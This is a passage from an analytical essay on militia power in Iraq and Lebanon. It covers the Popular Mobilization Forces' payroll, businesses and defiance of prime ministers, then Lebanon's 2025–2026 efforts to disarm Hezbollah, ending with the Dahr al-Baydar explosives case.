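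Governments gave the fighters the legal status and better pay set out in these texts, but rarely managed to carry out the provisions that took something from the commanders. Doing so was even harder because the state had been paying for the force since 2014. By 2019 Abdul-Mahdi had little left to offer in exchange for obedience, and withholding what the fighters already had would have meant a confrontation.

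### How the salaries strengthened the commanders

In the early years, Fayyadh signed cheques that unit commanders cashed at local banks. The commanders decided who stayed on the register and paid their men largely as they liked. Many kept up to 30 per cent of each man's pay for "unit funds", and some shared registered men's salaries with others who had no official post. Although the money was public, a commander could stop a fighter's pay. A father in the southern city of Nassiriya, whose sons had joined, told Mansour's researchers that men who refused orders would lose their government salaries.

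The posts were divided unequally among units. According to Knights and colleagues' study, Kataib Hezbollah's three brigades had 6,000 fighters in 2018 and Asaib Ahl al-Haq's three also had 6,000, all of them registered. Groups with less influence in the commission had to limit their numbers or divide their salaries among more fighters. Across the whole force, the budget covered 135,000 people in 2019, and about 24,000 more served without regular pay.

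State pay helped finance fighting abroad. A member of Kataib Hezbollah told Al-Tamimi that men in its brigades drew their PMF salaries while fighting outside Iraq. If one of them died there, the group registered the death as having happened inside Iraq so that his family would receive the benefits.

### Counting to 238,000

In 2023 the government of Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, prime minister since October 2022, drafted the largest budget in Iraq's history. Its appendices listed 238,000 people in the PMF, 116,000 more than in 2021, according to Middle East Eye's *Iraqi documents say Hashd al-Shaabi fighters have doubled in two years*. Over the same two years the defence ministry grew by only 25,000, to 450,000, and the interior ministry by about 22,000, to more than 700,000. Fayyadh disputed the PMF figures, saying on television that the force had grown from 170,000 to 204,000.

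The Washington Institute's *Extraordinary Popular Mobilization Force Expansion, by the Numbers* considers the higher membership count more likely and argues that the PMF was wary of appearing to expand too fast. It reports that funding rose from $2.16 billion to $2.6 billion, while Middle East Eye gives 3.56 trillion dinars, or $2.7 billion. Dividing the funding by each membership count gives a rough check on both.

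| Count | Members, 2021 | Members, 2023 | Growth | Budget per member, 2021 | Budget per member, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | 122,000 | 238,000 | 95% | $17,700 | $10,900 |
| Fayyadh | 170,000 | 204,000 | 20% | $12,700 | $12,700 |

Spending per member fell by almost 40 per cent in two years on the official count, but hardly changed on Fayyadh's. A fall that large would be strange for a force whose allies had just taken over the government. The 2021 baseline of 122,000 is also lower than the 135,000 authorised in 2019. So a good part of the apparent doubling probably came from officially registering men whom the commission was already supporting informally. The Washington Institute suggests something similar to explain why the money grew more slowly than the membership. This check is crude, because the budget pays for more than salaries, and it cannot show how many of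 the listed people exist.

Registration matters even if it adds no fighters, because dismissing a permanent state employee is much harder than ending support for a volunteer, and each employee has a claim to a pension. In September 2024 the cabinet approved still more money for PMF salaries and allowances without stating the amount, according to Mahmoud's *Iraqi government approves additional funding for influential paramilitary group*.

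### Men who exist only on pay day

Padded rolls are an old problem in Iraq's regular army too. A "ghost soldier" stays at home and splits his salary with the officer who keeps him on the payroll. Security officials and politicians have long suspected the PMF of the same practice, and Fayyadh himself has raised the problem of disputed rosters.

Abadi tried twice to find out how many fighters were real. In 2016 he appointed Mohsen al-Kaabi as a second deputy chairman, partly to prepare a cut of 25,000 salaries, but Kaabi soon resigned because of intimidation. In April 2018 gunmen murdered the PMF's finance director, Qassim al-Zubaidi, while he was preparing an audit for Abadi. The election the following month could also have indicated the PMF's size, because Iraqi soldiers and police vote before the public at special polling stations, which gives some idea of how many there are. The PMF instead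 voted on the same day as the public, inside its own bases.

Fingerprinting made more progress. The commission began registering fighters biometrically in October 2018 and had enrolled 80,000 of nearly 160,000 by March 2019. Payment by card was meant to bypass the commanders who had been handing out the cash. But the commission, where Muhandis had his power base, still issued the payment instructions, and a man who had collected pay in person without serving could still register his fingerprint and be paid. The reform shifted some power from individual commanders to the PMF's central leadership but gave little to the prime minister.

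### A company, free land and a secret fund

From 2018 the factions also pressed for a company of their own. Their allies proposed one that year and another in 2020, but foreign pressure and opposition from the government of Mustafa al-Kadhimi, prime minister from 2020 to 2022, stopped both. Sudani's cabinet approved a third proposal on 28 November 2022, about a month after taking office. The company is named after Muhandis, and the Washington Institute's *Profile* compares it to Khatam al-Anbia, the construction conglomerate of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

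The cabinet gave the Muhandis General Company capital of 100 billion dinars ($76 million), a tenth of it in cash and the rest in government property. Its articles allow it to build, mine, farm, import vehicles and run slaughterhouses. Unlike other borrowers, it does not have to put up collateral. In December 2022 it received 1.2 million acres of state land along the Saudi border for free, an area half the size of Lebanon, and early the next year it started planting trees there. In May 2023 a Badr deputy disclosed that the PMF's investment budget had gained another 400 billion dinars ($305 million) for the company to use. In March 2024 the company signed a memorandum with a Chinese state engineering firm.

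The company belongs to the PMF and so nominally comes under the prime minister. In practice he has few ways to check on it, because it shares the PMF's exemption from public audit. In 2023 the cabinet also authorised a fund for the PMF's "secret expenses". The fund was small, at 1.5 billion dinars ($1.2 million), but it set a precedent, because only the national intelligence service had been allowed one before.

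The Washington Institute calls the land grants "asset-stripping of the state", and much of its evidence supports that description. But the institute has campaigned for years against the Iran-backed factions and would be unlikely to dwell on any useful work the company did. Not everyone in the PMF gained from the grants. In the summer of 2024 Hamid al-Yasiri, who leads a PMF brigade loyal to Sistani, quarrelled with the company over land in the southern province of Muthanna, some of which the government had set aside for its employees' housing.

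An armed party with a business and land can pay people who aren't listed in any budget. It also depends less on the state's annual budget, so a future government that cuts the PMF's salaries will have less leverage than it would have had in 2016.

### Brigades that kept their leaders

The law fairly clearly puts the prime minister in command of the PMF. Its chairman and deputy have only the powers he delegates to them, directly or indirectly. In practice, control has depended on who recruited a brigade and who leads it. Kataib Hezbollah's men serve in Brigades 45, 46 and 47, and Asaib Ahl al-Haq's in 41, 42 and 43, but serving in numbered brigades did not change whom they followed.

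The difference was visible as early as March 2015, during the battle for Tikrit. When the offensive stalled, Abadi asked the American-led coalition for air strikes. Kataib Hezbollah threatened to shoot the aircraft down, and Asaib Ahl al-Haq suspended its part in the fighting until the bombing stopped. Knights and colleagues remark that no army or police unit could have done this. Open refusals were fairly rare, according to an Iraqi official they quote, because prime ministers knew better than to give orders that commanders would not follow, so counting refusals understates the problem.

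Some factions also control territory. Kataib Hezbollah took over Jurf al-Sakhar, a Sunni district south-west of Baghdad, after driving out Islamic State in 2014, and has since run the area, where it has its own oil refinery, fisheries and farms. Badr has long dominated security in Diyala province and has influence in the regular army there. According to Mansour, one man at one point led a Badr brigade of the PMF while serving as deputy commander of the federal police.

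Two small brigades in the Nineveh Plains, near Mosul, are the hardest case to interpret. Brigade 30 comes from the Shabak minority and Brigade 50 is nominally Christian. Both controlled lucrative checkpoints or territory. Abadi ordered them out in August 2018 and Abdul-Mahdi repeated the order in 2019, but they were still there in February 2020. Knights and colleagues report that Iran's ambassador advised Brigade 50 to ignore the prime minister and that Muhandis sent the brigades tanks. In Mansour's account, however, Muhandis wanted Brigade 30 to leave because he was trying to centralise the checkpoints' income. The brigade refused him too, and he had to let it keep the checkpoint.

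Muhandis may have changed his mind, or told different people different things. But if Mansour is right, the prime minister had a harder problem than a rival chain of command, because even an agreement with Muhandis, the most powerful man in the PMF, might not have bound its brigades.

### Two arrests

Kadhimi, a former intelligence chief whom the factions distrusted, twice tested whether PMF fighters would obey the prime minister over their own leaders.

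On the night of 25 June 2020, counter-terrorism troops arrested 14 members of Kataib Hezbollah and seized two rocket launchers. The troops had warrants under a law that carries the death penalty, and accused the men of preparing to fire on the Green Zone, Baghdad's fortified district of government offices and embassies. Armed militiamen then drove into the Green Zone and threatened the prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. The government handed the prisoners to the PMF, which has its own courts, like Iraq's other security forces. Four days after the raid, a PMF judge released nearly all of them. Kataib Hezbollah said the judge had dismissed the case for lack of evidence, but a government official told AFP that 13 were on bail and the charges still stood (*Iraq frees pro-Iran fighters held over rocket fire*, 2020). Nobody was prosecuted. The freed men posed for photographs stepping on pictures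 of Kadhimi, and Kataib Hezbollah announced that the state would never take, restrict or count its weapons.

The second arrest came in late May 2021, after gunmen killed the activist Ihab al-Wazni in Karbala. Counter-terrorism troops detained Qasim Muslih, who commanded the PMF in Anbar province and led his own faction. Security officials told Reuters that the arrest concerned attacks on American forces, while some media and analysts linked it to the killing of activists, according to Euronews (2021). PMF fighters surrounded Kadhimi's headquarters within hours of the arrest.

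This time the government had strengthened the defences of the Green Zone, as the Washington Institute noted, and it held Muslih for two weeks. But Kadhimi met Shia leaders to calm the crisis, and a committee that included PMF officials took over the inquiry. The case then went to an investigating judge inside the PMF, who ordered Muslih's release on 9 June. AP's *Iraqi militia commander, whose arrest stoked tensions, freed* (2021) reported that the head of Iran's Quds Force, the foreign arm of the Revolutionary Guards, arrived in Baghdad the same day.

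Clingendael's *Qassem Musleh and Iraq's popular mobilization forces* cautions against treating the release as proof that the PMF was in charge, and argues that the PMF had marked weaknesses. This argument has some merit, because the factions had lost popular support, the government's troops had obeyed Kadhimi, and nobody had fought. The evidence against Muslih may also have been poor. But strong cases would have run into the same trouble. Force got both suspects out of the regular justice system, and their files ended up with judges who belonged to the PMF, the organisation under investigation, whose separate justice system made their release legal.

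### Paid brigades and undeclared cells

Prime ministers also had to answer for attacks they had not ordered. In May 2019 drones flew from PMF sites at Jurf al-Sakhar to targets in Saudi Arabia, and rockets landed near American facilities in Iraq. Abdul-Mahdi responded on 18 June with a statement that banned any armed action outside his command and admitted to "quite a number of violations". The attacks continued, and from October 2019 to June 2020 nearly three dozen missile attacks on American troops and diplomats killed three American military personnel, a Briton and an Iraqi. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah and similar factions and bombed Kataib Hezbollah's bases, which put an Iraqi prime minister in much the same position as Fouad Siniora's cabinet in 2006.

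Kataib Hezbollah praised the attacks without claiming them. After Muhandis's death, a series of new groups appeared with no official link to the PMF Commission, including Usbat al-Thaireen and the Islamic Resistance Army. Mansour sees them as Kataib Hezbollah's way of avenging him, and reports that the Islamic Resistance Army claimed to have received 2,500 fighters from Kataib Hezbollah. That number may be a boast, but other evidence also points to overlapping membership. A May 2019 video in which an unknown "front" called for war on the Americans showed the flags of several PMF brigades, including Badr's, though the commission denied any connection.

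A faction that has both registered brigades and unregistered cells can draw state salaries through the brigades and carry out attacks through the cells. The prime minister can then truthfully deny having ordered an attack, and the PMF can deny having carried it out. He cannot discipline a unit that does not officially exist, and to punish a brigade he suspects, he has to prove its link to the cell in the PMF's own court.

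### Losing the vote and forming the government

In the May 2018 election the factions' popularity had matched their strength fairly well. Their alliance, Fateh, won 48 seats, second only to the 54 won by the movement of Muqtada al-Sadr, a Shia cleric with his own militia and a mass following among the poor. Asaib Ahl al-Haq went from one deputy to 15, and within months Fateh had attracted about a dozen defectors from other lists, including Fayyadh.

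From October 2019, young Iraqis in Baghdad and the Shia south protested against corruption and the whole governing class, and the crackdown killed more than 600 people. Many protesters blamed the PMF. Abdul-Mahdi resigned, and in the October 2021 election Fateh fell to about 20 seats. Kataib Hezbollah's first party list won one seat. Sadr won 73 and planned to form a majority government with Sunni and Kurdish partners, which would have ended the custom of choosing the prime minister by agreement among the Shia parties. He also wanted to break the factions' hold on the PMF.

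The losing parties still had their brigades, salaries and officials. Their supporters tried to storm the Green Zone, and in November two explosive drones hit Kadhimi's house. None of this changed the election result. The parties gained more from a February 2022 ruling by the Federal Supreme Court that parliament could elect a president, the first step in forming a government, only if two thirds of its members attended. This required 220 deputies, so 110 could block the vote by staying away. Sadr's coalition had a majority but not two thirds. The Coordination Framework, in which Fateh had joined Maliki and other Shia leaders, could therefore deny parliament a quorum, much as Hezbollah's alliance had been able to deny one to Lebanon's cabinet.

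Critics accuse the judges of serving the factions. The ruling had some basis, since the constitution already requires a two-thirds vote of deputies to elect a president in the first round, but it removed the easier second round that Sadr had counted on. Pressure from outside parliament added to the deadlock. In March 2022 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Erbil, the capital of the Kurdistan Region, whose largest party was Sadr's partner. Rockets and drones struck Kurdish energy sites over the following months.

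Sadr lost patience and in June told all 73 of his deputies to resign. By law, their seats went to the runners-up, most of whom belonged to the Coordination Framework. His followers then occupied parliament, and in late August his militia fought the factions' forces in the Green Zone until he ordered his men home. Sadr also had brigades in the PMF, so the state was probably paying men on both sides. The Coordination Framework made Sudani prime minister that October.

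Force only partly explains how the armed losers overcame the election result. Sadr also had many armed men, and he gave up his seats when he could have kept them and blocked his rivals in turn. The factions' weapons made it riskier for the Kurds and Sunnis to join him, and in August kept him from reversing his mistake by taking the Green Zone. A party without fighters that had lost more than half its seats might have ended up in opposition. The factions kept all their coercive power because neither their payroll nor their arsenal depended on how many deputies they had.

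Kataib Hezbollah was one of the strongest factions in the PMF, even though its party allies won no seats in 2018 and many Iraqis could not name its leaders. Abu Fadak, who became the commission's chief of staff after Muhandis, came from its ranks. Mansour classes it as a "vanguard" network, which has a united leadership but weak ties to the public, in contrast to "parochial" networks such as the Sadrists, which have many followers but split constantly.

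The factions did not obey the prime minister even though they had chosen him. When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, some resumed attacks on American forces, although their political allies now ran the government that would have to deal with the consequences.

### Captured by militias, or made of them

Many American analysts, and many Iraqis, believe that Iran-backed militias have captured the state, diverting its institutions from their proper work to enrich and protect themselves. Knights and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the PMF's leaders behaved "like a parallel state", with separate prisons, courts and illegal businesses. They thought this was still reversible, and advised freezing the force at 135,000 members and its budget at $2.16 billion, putting a brave and well-connected reformer in charge, and turning it into a normal service over five to ten years. Within three years Iraq's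 government had exceeded both limits.

Mansour argues that power in Iraq has never resided mainly in formal institutions, so there was no separate state to capture. Power runs through networks that link fighters with deputies, ministers, businessmen and senior civil servants, and the PMF's networks are some among many. All the main parties since 2003, including Kurdish and Sunni ones, have relied on armed men, and all place loyalists in the roughly 5,000 senior civil service posts known as the "special grades", where a director-general may answer to his party before his minister. Kataib Hezbollah's representative in Basra became head of the state petrochemicals company through the same system.

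The two accounts predict different results from removing a leading militia figure. If a small group had captured the state, killing Muhandis should have weakened its control. Mansour found that the PMF instead became less coherent, new armed groups multiplied, and several useful intermediaries went into hiding. He wrote only a year after the killing, but later events have mostly supported his account. The factions lost their leader in 2020 and most of their seats in 2021, yet by the end of 2022 they were closer to the centre of government than before.

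The capture account better explains the timing of what came next. Kadhimi's government had refused the PMF a company, and Sudani's approved one in its sixth cabinet meeting. The secret fund and the largest recorded rise in membership followed within months. If the PMF were one network among many, a change of prime minister should not have made so much difference. A security official told Middle East Eye that the PMF was in effect the "military wing" of the Coordination Framework, and that it was natural for the alliance to strengthen the PMF when it could.

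Mansour's description also makes the factions sound more ordinary than they were. Other parties had loyal officials and some had militias, but the PMF's factions surrounded the prime minister's office in 2020 and 2021 to free a prisoner. Iraqi parties had probably long divided the state among themselves, as Mansour argues, and the factions' weapons and Iranian support probably let them take a growing share after 2014. This would make reform harder than Knights and colleagues hoped, because the politicians who would have to restrain the factions use many of the same methods, and some need support from the factions' deputies to stay in office, much as Colombian politicians gained from paramilitaries' votes.

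### Who can stop the pay

Hezbollah's fighters are not on Lebanon's military payroll. Their wages came mostly from Iran, so Lebanese prime ministers could not threaten to withhold them and did not have to defend them in a budget. The Iraqi government pays the PMF, and depends on oil for more than 90 per cent of its revenue. A fall in the oil price might therefore stop most PMF members' pay, but a crisis in Tehran would not by itself do so, even though factions such as Kataib Hezbollah also received Iranian weapons and money.

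In June 2025 the fighters' salaries stopped when Ki-Card, the company that handled the electronic payments, refused to disburse them, citing banking considerations and international pressure. Paying the fighters should have given Baghdad an advantage that Beirut lacked, but the Iraqi government was not the one using the salaries as leverage. A member of parliament's finance committee blamed the United States, which had influence over Iraq's banks and the card networks, according to Noon Post's *Are Iraq’s Militias Facing a Silent Shutdown?* (2026). Iraqi officials looked for a way around the restrictions, and after a delay of about ten days some payments began to arrive through private banks.

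The card system, meant to free fighters from their commanders, had also given foreign governments a way to interrupt their pay. American officials could threaten a payment company with the loss of its business, but Sudani would have threatened his own coalition by withholding salaries. A long stoppage would also have hurt the wrong people, since members of Sunni tribal units and Sistani loyalists were on the same payroll as Kataib Hezbollah fighters. The factions with Iranian support and their own businesses could have held out the longest.

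A Lebanese government that wanted to disarm Hezbollah could negotiate with one organisation, whose leaders could order their fighters to comply. To disarm the PMF, Iraq would need several leaders to agree, and each would have to trust that the others were giving up their weapons too. Fayyadh could sign for the PMF but could not make Kataib Hezbollah comply, and the experience with Brigade 30 suggests that even Muhandis could not have made everyone comply. To dissolve the PMF, Iraq would also have to find other work or pensions for some 200,000 people whom the law already recognises as members of its armed forces, whereas Lebanon could demand Hezbollah's weapons without dismissing anyone from a public job.

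## What happened in Lebanon when Hezbollah was weakened, 2024 to 2026

Lebanon's government first set out to take Hezbollah's weapons in August 2025, after a war with Israel had killed most of the party's leaders and destroyed much of its arsenal. Hezbollah's formal share of power had hardly changed. It still had 13 deputies, the Shia still had 27 seats in parliament, and Amal's leader, Nabih Berri, was still speaker. But Hezbollah and its allies had lost the blocking third of cabinet seats, which the constitution had never guaranteed them. By December 2026 the rest of the cabinet could outvote Hezbollah on any subject, but the government was still unwilling to fight it.

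### The losses of 2024

For most of the first year after October 2023, Hezbollah and Israel exchanged fire across the border without a full war. Israel escalated in September 2024. On 17 and 18 September, explosives it had hidden in Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies killed dozens of people and wounded about 3,000. An air strike killed Hassan Nasrallah on 27 September, and another killed his expected successor a few days later. Israeli troops then invaded the south. Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's deputy, took over a party that had lost most of its senior commanders.

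Estimates of Hezbollah's losses are also partisan. Sources close to Hezbollah put its dead at up to 4,000, about eight times CSIS's count for the 2006 war. In late October 2024 Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who had reason to exaggerate the damage, said that Hezbollah had about a fifth of its rockets and missiles left. Even if he was right, a fifth of the pre-war estimates of 75,000 to 200,000 would be 15,000 to 40,000, at least as many as Hezbollah had in 2006.

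These losses probably weakened Hezbollah more against Israel than against other Lebanese. Infantry mattered more than rockets inside Lebanon, and most of the party's infantry survived. If 4,000 of its roughly 30,000 active fighters died, it still had far more trained men than any other Lebanese party.

Under the ceasefire of 27 November 2024, Israel had 60 days to withdraw, Hezbollah was to move its fighters and weapons north of the Litani river, and the Lebanese army was to take over the south. An American-chaired committee would monitor both sides. The text listed the state forces that could carry arms in Lebanon and required the government to dismantle unauthorised military sites, "starting with" the area south of the Litani. Hezbollah's leaders said the deal covered only that area, but the American and Lebanese governments applied it to the whole country. Israel kept five hilltop positions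 after an extended deadline passed in February 2025, and went on bombing what it called Hezbollah targets almost daily.

Hezbollah also lost its main supply route. Iran had sent weapons overland through Syria until President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown on 8 December 2024. The new Syrian authorities are hostile to Hezbollah and regularly intercept shipments. In July 2026 they stopped long-range missiles, anti-tank missiles and drones at the Iraqi border, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria seizes arms shipment on Iraq border destined for Hezbollah* (2026). According to ISW's *Iran Update August 7 2025* (2025), a bulletin from an American research institute, Iran turned to smuggling by sea, though Lebanese officials denied this. ISW expected smuggling through ports to be harder than across a border that an ally controlled. Seizures show that Iran was still trying to resupply Hezbollah, but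 not how much got through.

### A cabinet without a blocking third

Lebanon had been without a president since October 2022. On 9 January 2025 parliament voted on General Joseph Aoun, the army's commander and no relation of Michel Aoun. He won 71 votes in the first round, short of the 86 he needed, because the deputies of Hezbollah and Amal withheld their votes. They met him that day, and he won 99 votes in the second round. The two parties had the same seats in parliament as before and could still hold up a vote that required two-thirds. Choosing a prime minister takes only a simple majority of deputies, and on 13 January a majority named Nawaf Salam, a judge, without the two parties' support.

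Salam's cabinet, formed on 8 February, had 24 ministers. Nine could have blocked a major decision or brought the cabinet down, but Hezbollah and Amal had only two each. A fifth Shia minister, Fadi Makki, belonged to neither party. Michel Aoun's party, which had supplied many of the opposition's ministers after Doha, stayed out of the cabinet. Hezbollah and Amal still had four ministers between them in December 2026, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026).

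Amal kept the finance ministry, whose minister must sign most decrees involving public money. The minister could still obstruct some government business but could not stop the cabinet from meeting or making decisions.

In Fearon's model, a party that becomes much weaker than its share of power implies should expect its partners to take some of that share back. Hezbollah's partners took back ministries, which the parties renegotiate with every new government. Reducing the Shia quota in parliament would have been harder, because it would have meant reopening the Taif Agreement. Salam's policy statement committed the state to a monopoly on arms and dropped the old language about a right to resist. Hezbollah's deputies still voted confidence in his government. They may have preferred two ministries to none, and their voters needed help with rebuilding. The World Bank estimated that Lebanon's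 recovery would cost $11 billion.

No civil war broke out at this point, though Powell's result about sudden shifts might have suggested one. His condition depends on what the two sides could win by fighting each other, and the war had changed the balance between Hezbollah and Israel much more than the balance between Hezbollah and the Lebanese army. A fight at home would also have badly damaged both sides.

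### The disarmament plan and its phases

On 5 August 2025 the cabinet told the army to write a plan for bringing all weapons under state control by the end of the year. Two days later it endorsed the aims of a paper by Tom Barrack, an American envoy, which proposed that Hezbollah disarm in exchange for an Israeli withdrawal in stages over 120 days. The Shia ministers walked out, but the others continued the meeting. The cabinet had 24 ministers and needed 16 for a quorum, so nine would have had to leave to break it.

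The army presented its plan on 5 September. The ministers "welcomed" rather than "approved" it, kept it secret and set no firm deadline for the plan as a whole. Accounts differ on whether it had four phases or five, possibly because some reports confused it with Barrack's paper, which had four stages. The first phase covered the land south of the Litani, and the second covered the stretch from there to the Awali river, about 40 kilometres south of Beirut. Later phases covered Beirut and the Bekaa valley, where Hezbollah has some of its most important bases.

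In August 2025 an explosion killed six soldiers who were dismantling a depot at Wadi Zibqin, near the Israeli border. A military source quoted by DW said the blast happened inside a Hezbollah facility.

On 8 January 2026 the army declared the first phase complete, except in places that Israel still held. The government's original deadline for the whole country had passed a week earlier. In February the government said the second phase would take at least four months.

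### The war of March 2026 and the June framework

The second phase had hardly begun when Hezbollah went to war again, firing rockets into northern Israel on 2 March, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war lasted three months and killed nearly 4,000 people in Lebanon, according to the Associated Press' *Lebanon's PM vows thorough investigation after explosives-laden truck seized at checkpoint* (2026). Israel invaded and has since occupied a band of the south, far more than the five hilltops it held before.

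Hezbollah attacked in solidarity with Tehran, according to Reuters' *Hezbollah says it owned confiscated explosives, meant to attack Israel* (2026). Iran, which had armed and funded Hezbollah, was under attack. Hezbollah's position in Lebanon alone would have given it little reason to start a war it was badly placed to fight. Its defenders can reply that Israel had never stopped bombing Lebanon and would probably have attacked in force sooner or later. That might explain why Hezbollah wanted to fight, but not why it attacked that week.

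Within hours of the rockets, the cabinet declared all of Hezbollah's military activities illegal. This went further than the 2025 plan, under which Hezbollah's weapons would be collected over time, by making it an offence to use or move them in the meantime. The ban also ended, at least on paper, the distinction between a militia and a "resistance" that earlier governments had used to exempt Hezbollah from Taif.

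A new ceasefire followed in June, along with a framework agreement between Israel and Lebanon. Naharnet's *'Son of Hezbollah official' is one of two held* (2026) reports that the agreement provides for Hezbollah's disarmament, a gradual Israeli withdrawal and the deployment of the Lebanese army in the south. An LBCI headline from 26 June describes the agreement as "trilateral" and reports that Lebanon's ambassador in Washington saw it as a first step toward restoring sovereignty. Disarmament was now both a domestic policy and part of an agreement with a foreign state, to which Hezbollah was not a party.

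### The truck at Dahr al-Baydar

In early October 2026 police stopped a vehicle carrying explosives at Dahr al-Baydar, a mountain pass on the main road from the Bekaa to Beirut. The best-supported date is Monday 5 October, which appears in Xinhua's *Clashes continue as Hezbollah supporters protest over explosives case* (2026) and in a Lebanese outlet cited by Naharnet's *Suspected Hezbollah members caught transporting 500 kg of explosives in car* (2026). Naharnet cites another Lebanese outlet for Sunday the 4th, and a judicial source told AFP that it was Thursday the 8th.

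Judicial officials told the Associated Press that the cargo weighed 780 kilograms, including 250 of TNT and 250 of the plastic explosive C4. The two men in the vehicle told investigators that they had orders to take it from Baalbek to a contact south of Beirut, and that nobody had explained its purpose. Many Lebanese feared car bombs. Salam reminded the public that assassins had used C4 in several of the country's political murders, and called the shipment a "criminal operation".

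On 15 October Hassan Fadlallah, a Hezbollah deputy, acknowledged that the vehicle and its cargo belonged to the party and demanded both back, along with the release of the two men. He said the explosives were for use against Israeli troops in the south. A Lebanese security source and a Hezbollah official separately told Reuters that they were meant for attack drones. The security source had less reason than Hezbollah to give an innocent account, so this explanation is more likely than an assassination plot. But Fadlallah's statement also amounted to admitting that Hezbollah was breaking the March ban, which he seemed to regard as having no force.

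The government had to decide which court should hear the case. A military court already had it, and Hezbollah wanted it to stay there. Ministers hostile to Hezbollah wanted to send it to the Judicial Council, Lebanon's highest court for crimes against national security, whose rulings are final. On 22 October the cabinet put off the decision until the investigation was finished. According to local reports in Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026), Berri had advised Salam and President Aoun against a referral, to avoid a confrontation with Hezbollah. The ministers from Hezbollah and Amal reportedly attended only after receiving guarantees against a surprise vote. Ministers from the Lebanese Forces walked out in protest.

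Four of the 24 ministers thus got a postponement that they could not have won by a vote. Fear of unrest in the streets probably helped them. Another reason to wait was that judicial officials worried an early referral would complicate the investigation, according to The Levant Files' *Lebanon's Dahr al-Baydar Crisis* (2026).

On 30 October a military prosecutor charged 13 people with crimes against state security, possession of explosives and forming illegal associations. Two were in custody and 11 at large, according to an Associated Press report in Ya Libnan's *Lebanese military court judge charges 13 people over Hezbollah explosives truck* (2026). The prosecutor knew five of them only by their noms de guerre. The television station MTV identified two of the accused as Hezbollah security officials, according to Naharnet's *13 charged in Hezbollah explosives case* (2026).

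### The referral of 1 December

The cabinet took up the referral again on 1 December. Hezbollah called its supporters to a rally that moved toward the presidential palace, where the ministers were meeting. AFP's correspondents saw hundreds of people, while the Associated Press reported thousands (Naharnet, *Hezbollah supporters rally, block roads as cabinet refers explosives case*, 2026). Other supporters blocked roads in and around Beirut with trucks and burning tyres.

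The cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council anyway, together with "anyone who the investigation shows is involved". That phrase may explain much of Hezbollah's anger, since it allows investigators to trace the driver's orders to whoever gave them. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, while Amal's two objected but stayed.

It is unclear whether the cabinet voted on the referral. PressTV's *Hezbollah ministers walk out as Lebanese government moves against resistance* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that it passed without a vote, while Ya Libnan's *Hezbollah fails to sway Lebanese gov’t over explosives case* (2026) describes a vote in which Amal's ministers opposed it. The referral passed in either case. Ya Libnan also wrongly credits Amal's ministers with preserving the quorum. The cabinet needed only 16 ministers, and 20 would have remained if all four had left.

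When every Shia minister resigned in 2006, the opposition argued for 18 months that the cabinet had no right to govern without them. Hezbollah could not easily make that argument in December 2026 because Amal's ministers were still taking part in the cabinet. Berri later made clear that they would not resign, and he publicly supported the army. Amal also reportedly discouraged its supporters from joining the protests. Berri still describes Amal's relationship with Hezbollah as strategic, so this was a disagreement over tactics and not necessarily a break.

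The protests continued every day that week and became more violent. A car hit and killed a soldier on the airport road on the first night, and the army detained the driver. On 2 December demonstrators threw stones, fireworks and Molotov cocktails at soldiers guarding the Serail, and the soldiers used tear gas. Salam told reporters that this was "warfare, not exercising the right to protest" and said the clashes had injured more than 60 soldiers and more than 20 members of other security forces by 5 December, according to Naharnet's *Fresh clashes with Hezbollah supporters* (2026).

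Qassem promised the same day to keep protesting "indefinitely" by peaceful means. He described Hezbollah as being in "a defensive posture regarding our existence", according to Al-Monitor's *Hezbollah vows to protest Lebanon govt 'indefinitely' as violence flares* (2026). But he denied any intention of clashing with the army, whose commander had just met Fadlallah to discuss keeping the protests peaceful. The Levant Files found no established evidence that Hezbollah's leaders had ordered the attacks on soldiers.

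In May 2008 a cabinet also moved against part of Hezbollah's military system, but Hezbollah's fighters took west Beirut and the cabinet gave in. Fares Souaid, a former deputy who opposes Hezbollah, attributes the different outcome this time to what the party has lost since, including its ally in Damascus and many of its leaders. He adds that in 2008 its front with Israel was quiet, which left it free to fight at home, and that the army was lenient. Soldiers did stand aside in 2008, whereas in 2026 they cleared roads, fired rubber-tipped bullets and closed off neighbourhoods with barbed wire.

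Souaid's explanation of why Hezbollah could not repeat 2008 is plausible, but the party may have chosen not to. It had less at stake than in 2008, because a criminal case threatens some of its officials, whereas losing its telephone network would have damaged its whole command. The outcome was also still open. On 4 December, according to a judicial source, officials had not yet agreed on an investigating judge, and Berri had suggested finding one acceptable to all sides. Depending on who is chosen, Hezbollah might still get a narrower investigation than the cabinet's decision allows.

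### What the government decided and what it enforced

| Date | Decision or agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Bring all weapons under state control by the end of the year | By January 2026 the army had finished only the area south of the Litani, apart from places Israel held |
| February 2026 | Allow at least four months for the second phase | War began within weeks |
| 2 March 2026 | Ban Hezbollah's military activities | Hezbollah fought for three months and was still moving explosives in October |
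| June 2026 | Exchange disarmament for a gradual Israeli withdrawal | In December Israel still held part of the south and Hezbollah still had weapons |
| 1 December 2026 | Send the explosives case to the Judicial Council | Three days later the case had no investigating judge |

Even the first phase, the government's clearest success, looks less complete after the March war. The army could clear only the depots it found, and Hezbollah was still able to break the calm with rocket fire and fight Israeli troops for three months. The war does not prove that the army's declaration was false, though, because some of Hezbollah's weapons were north of the Litani, where the plan had not yet started.

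Most of the known seizures depended on routine checks or luck. On 29 July 2026, police raided a home in central Beirut over a family dispute and reportedly found detonators, explosives and maps, according to Long War Journal's *Lebanese security forces incidentally discover Hezbollah weapons cache during raid* (2026). On 12 October, soldiers near the Syrian border seized about 200 kilograms of explosives, but the smugglers escaped into Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese Army Seizes More Explosives as PM Vows Firm Response* (2026). Seven other trucks may have used the Dahr al-Baydar road before police stopped one there in October, but this claim deserves little weight because its source, Naharnet's *Dahr al-Baidar truck seized but 7 others passed through the area* (2026), cites a newspaper quoting diplomats on a foreign embassy's report.

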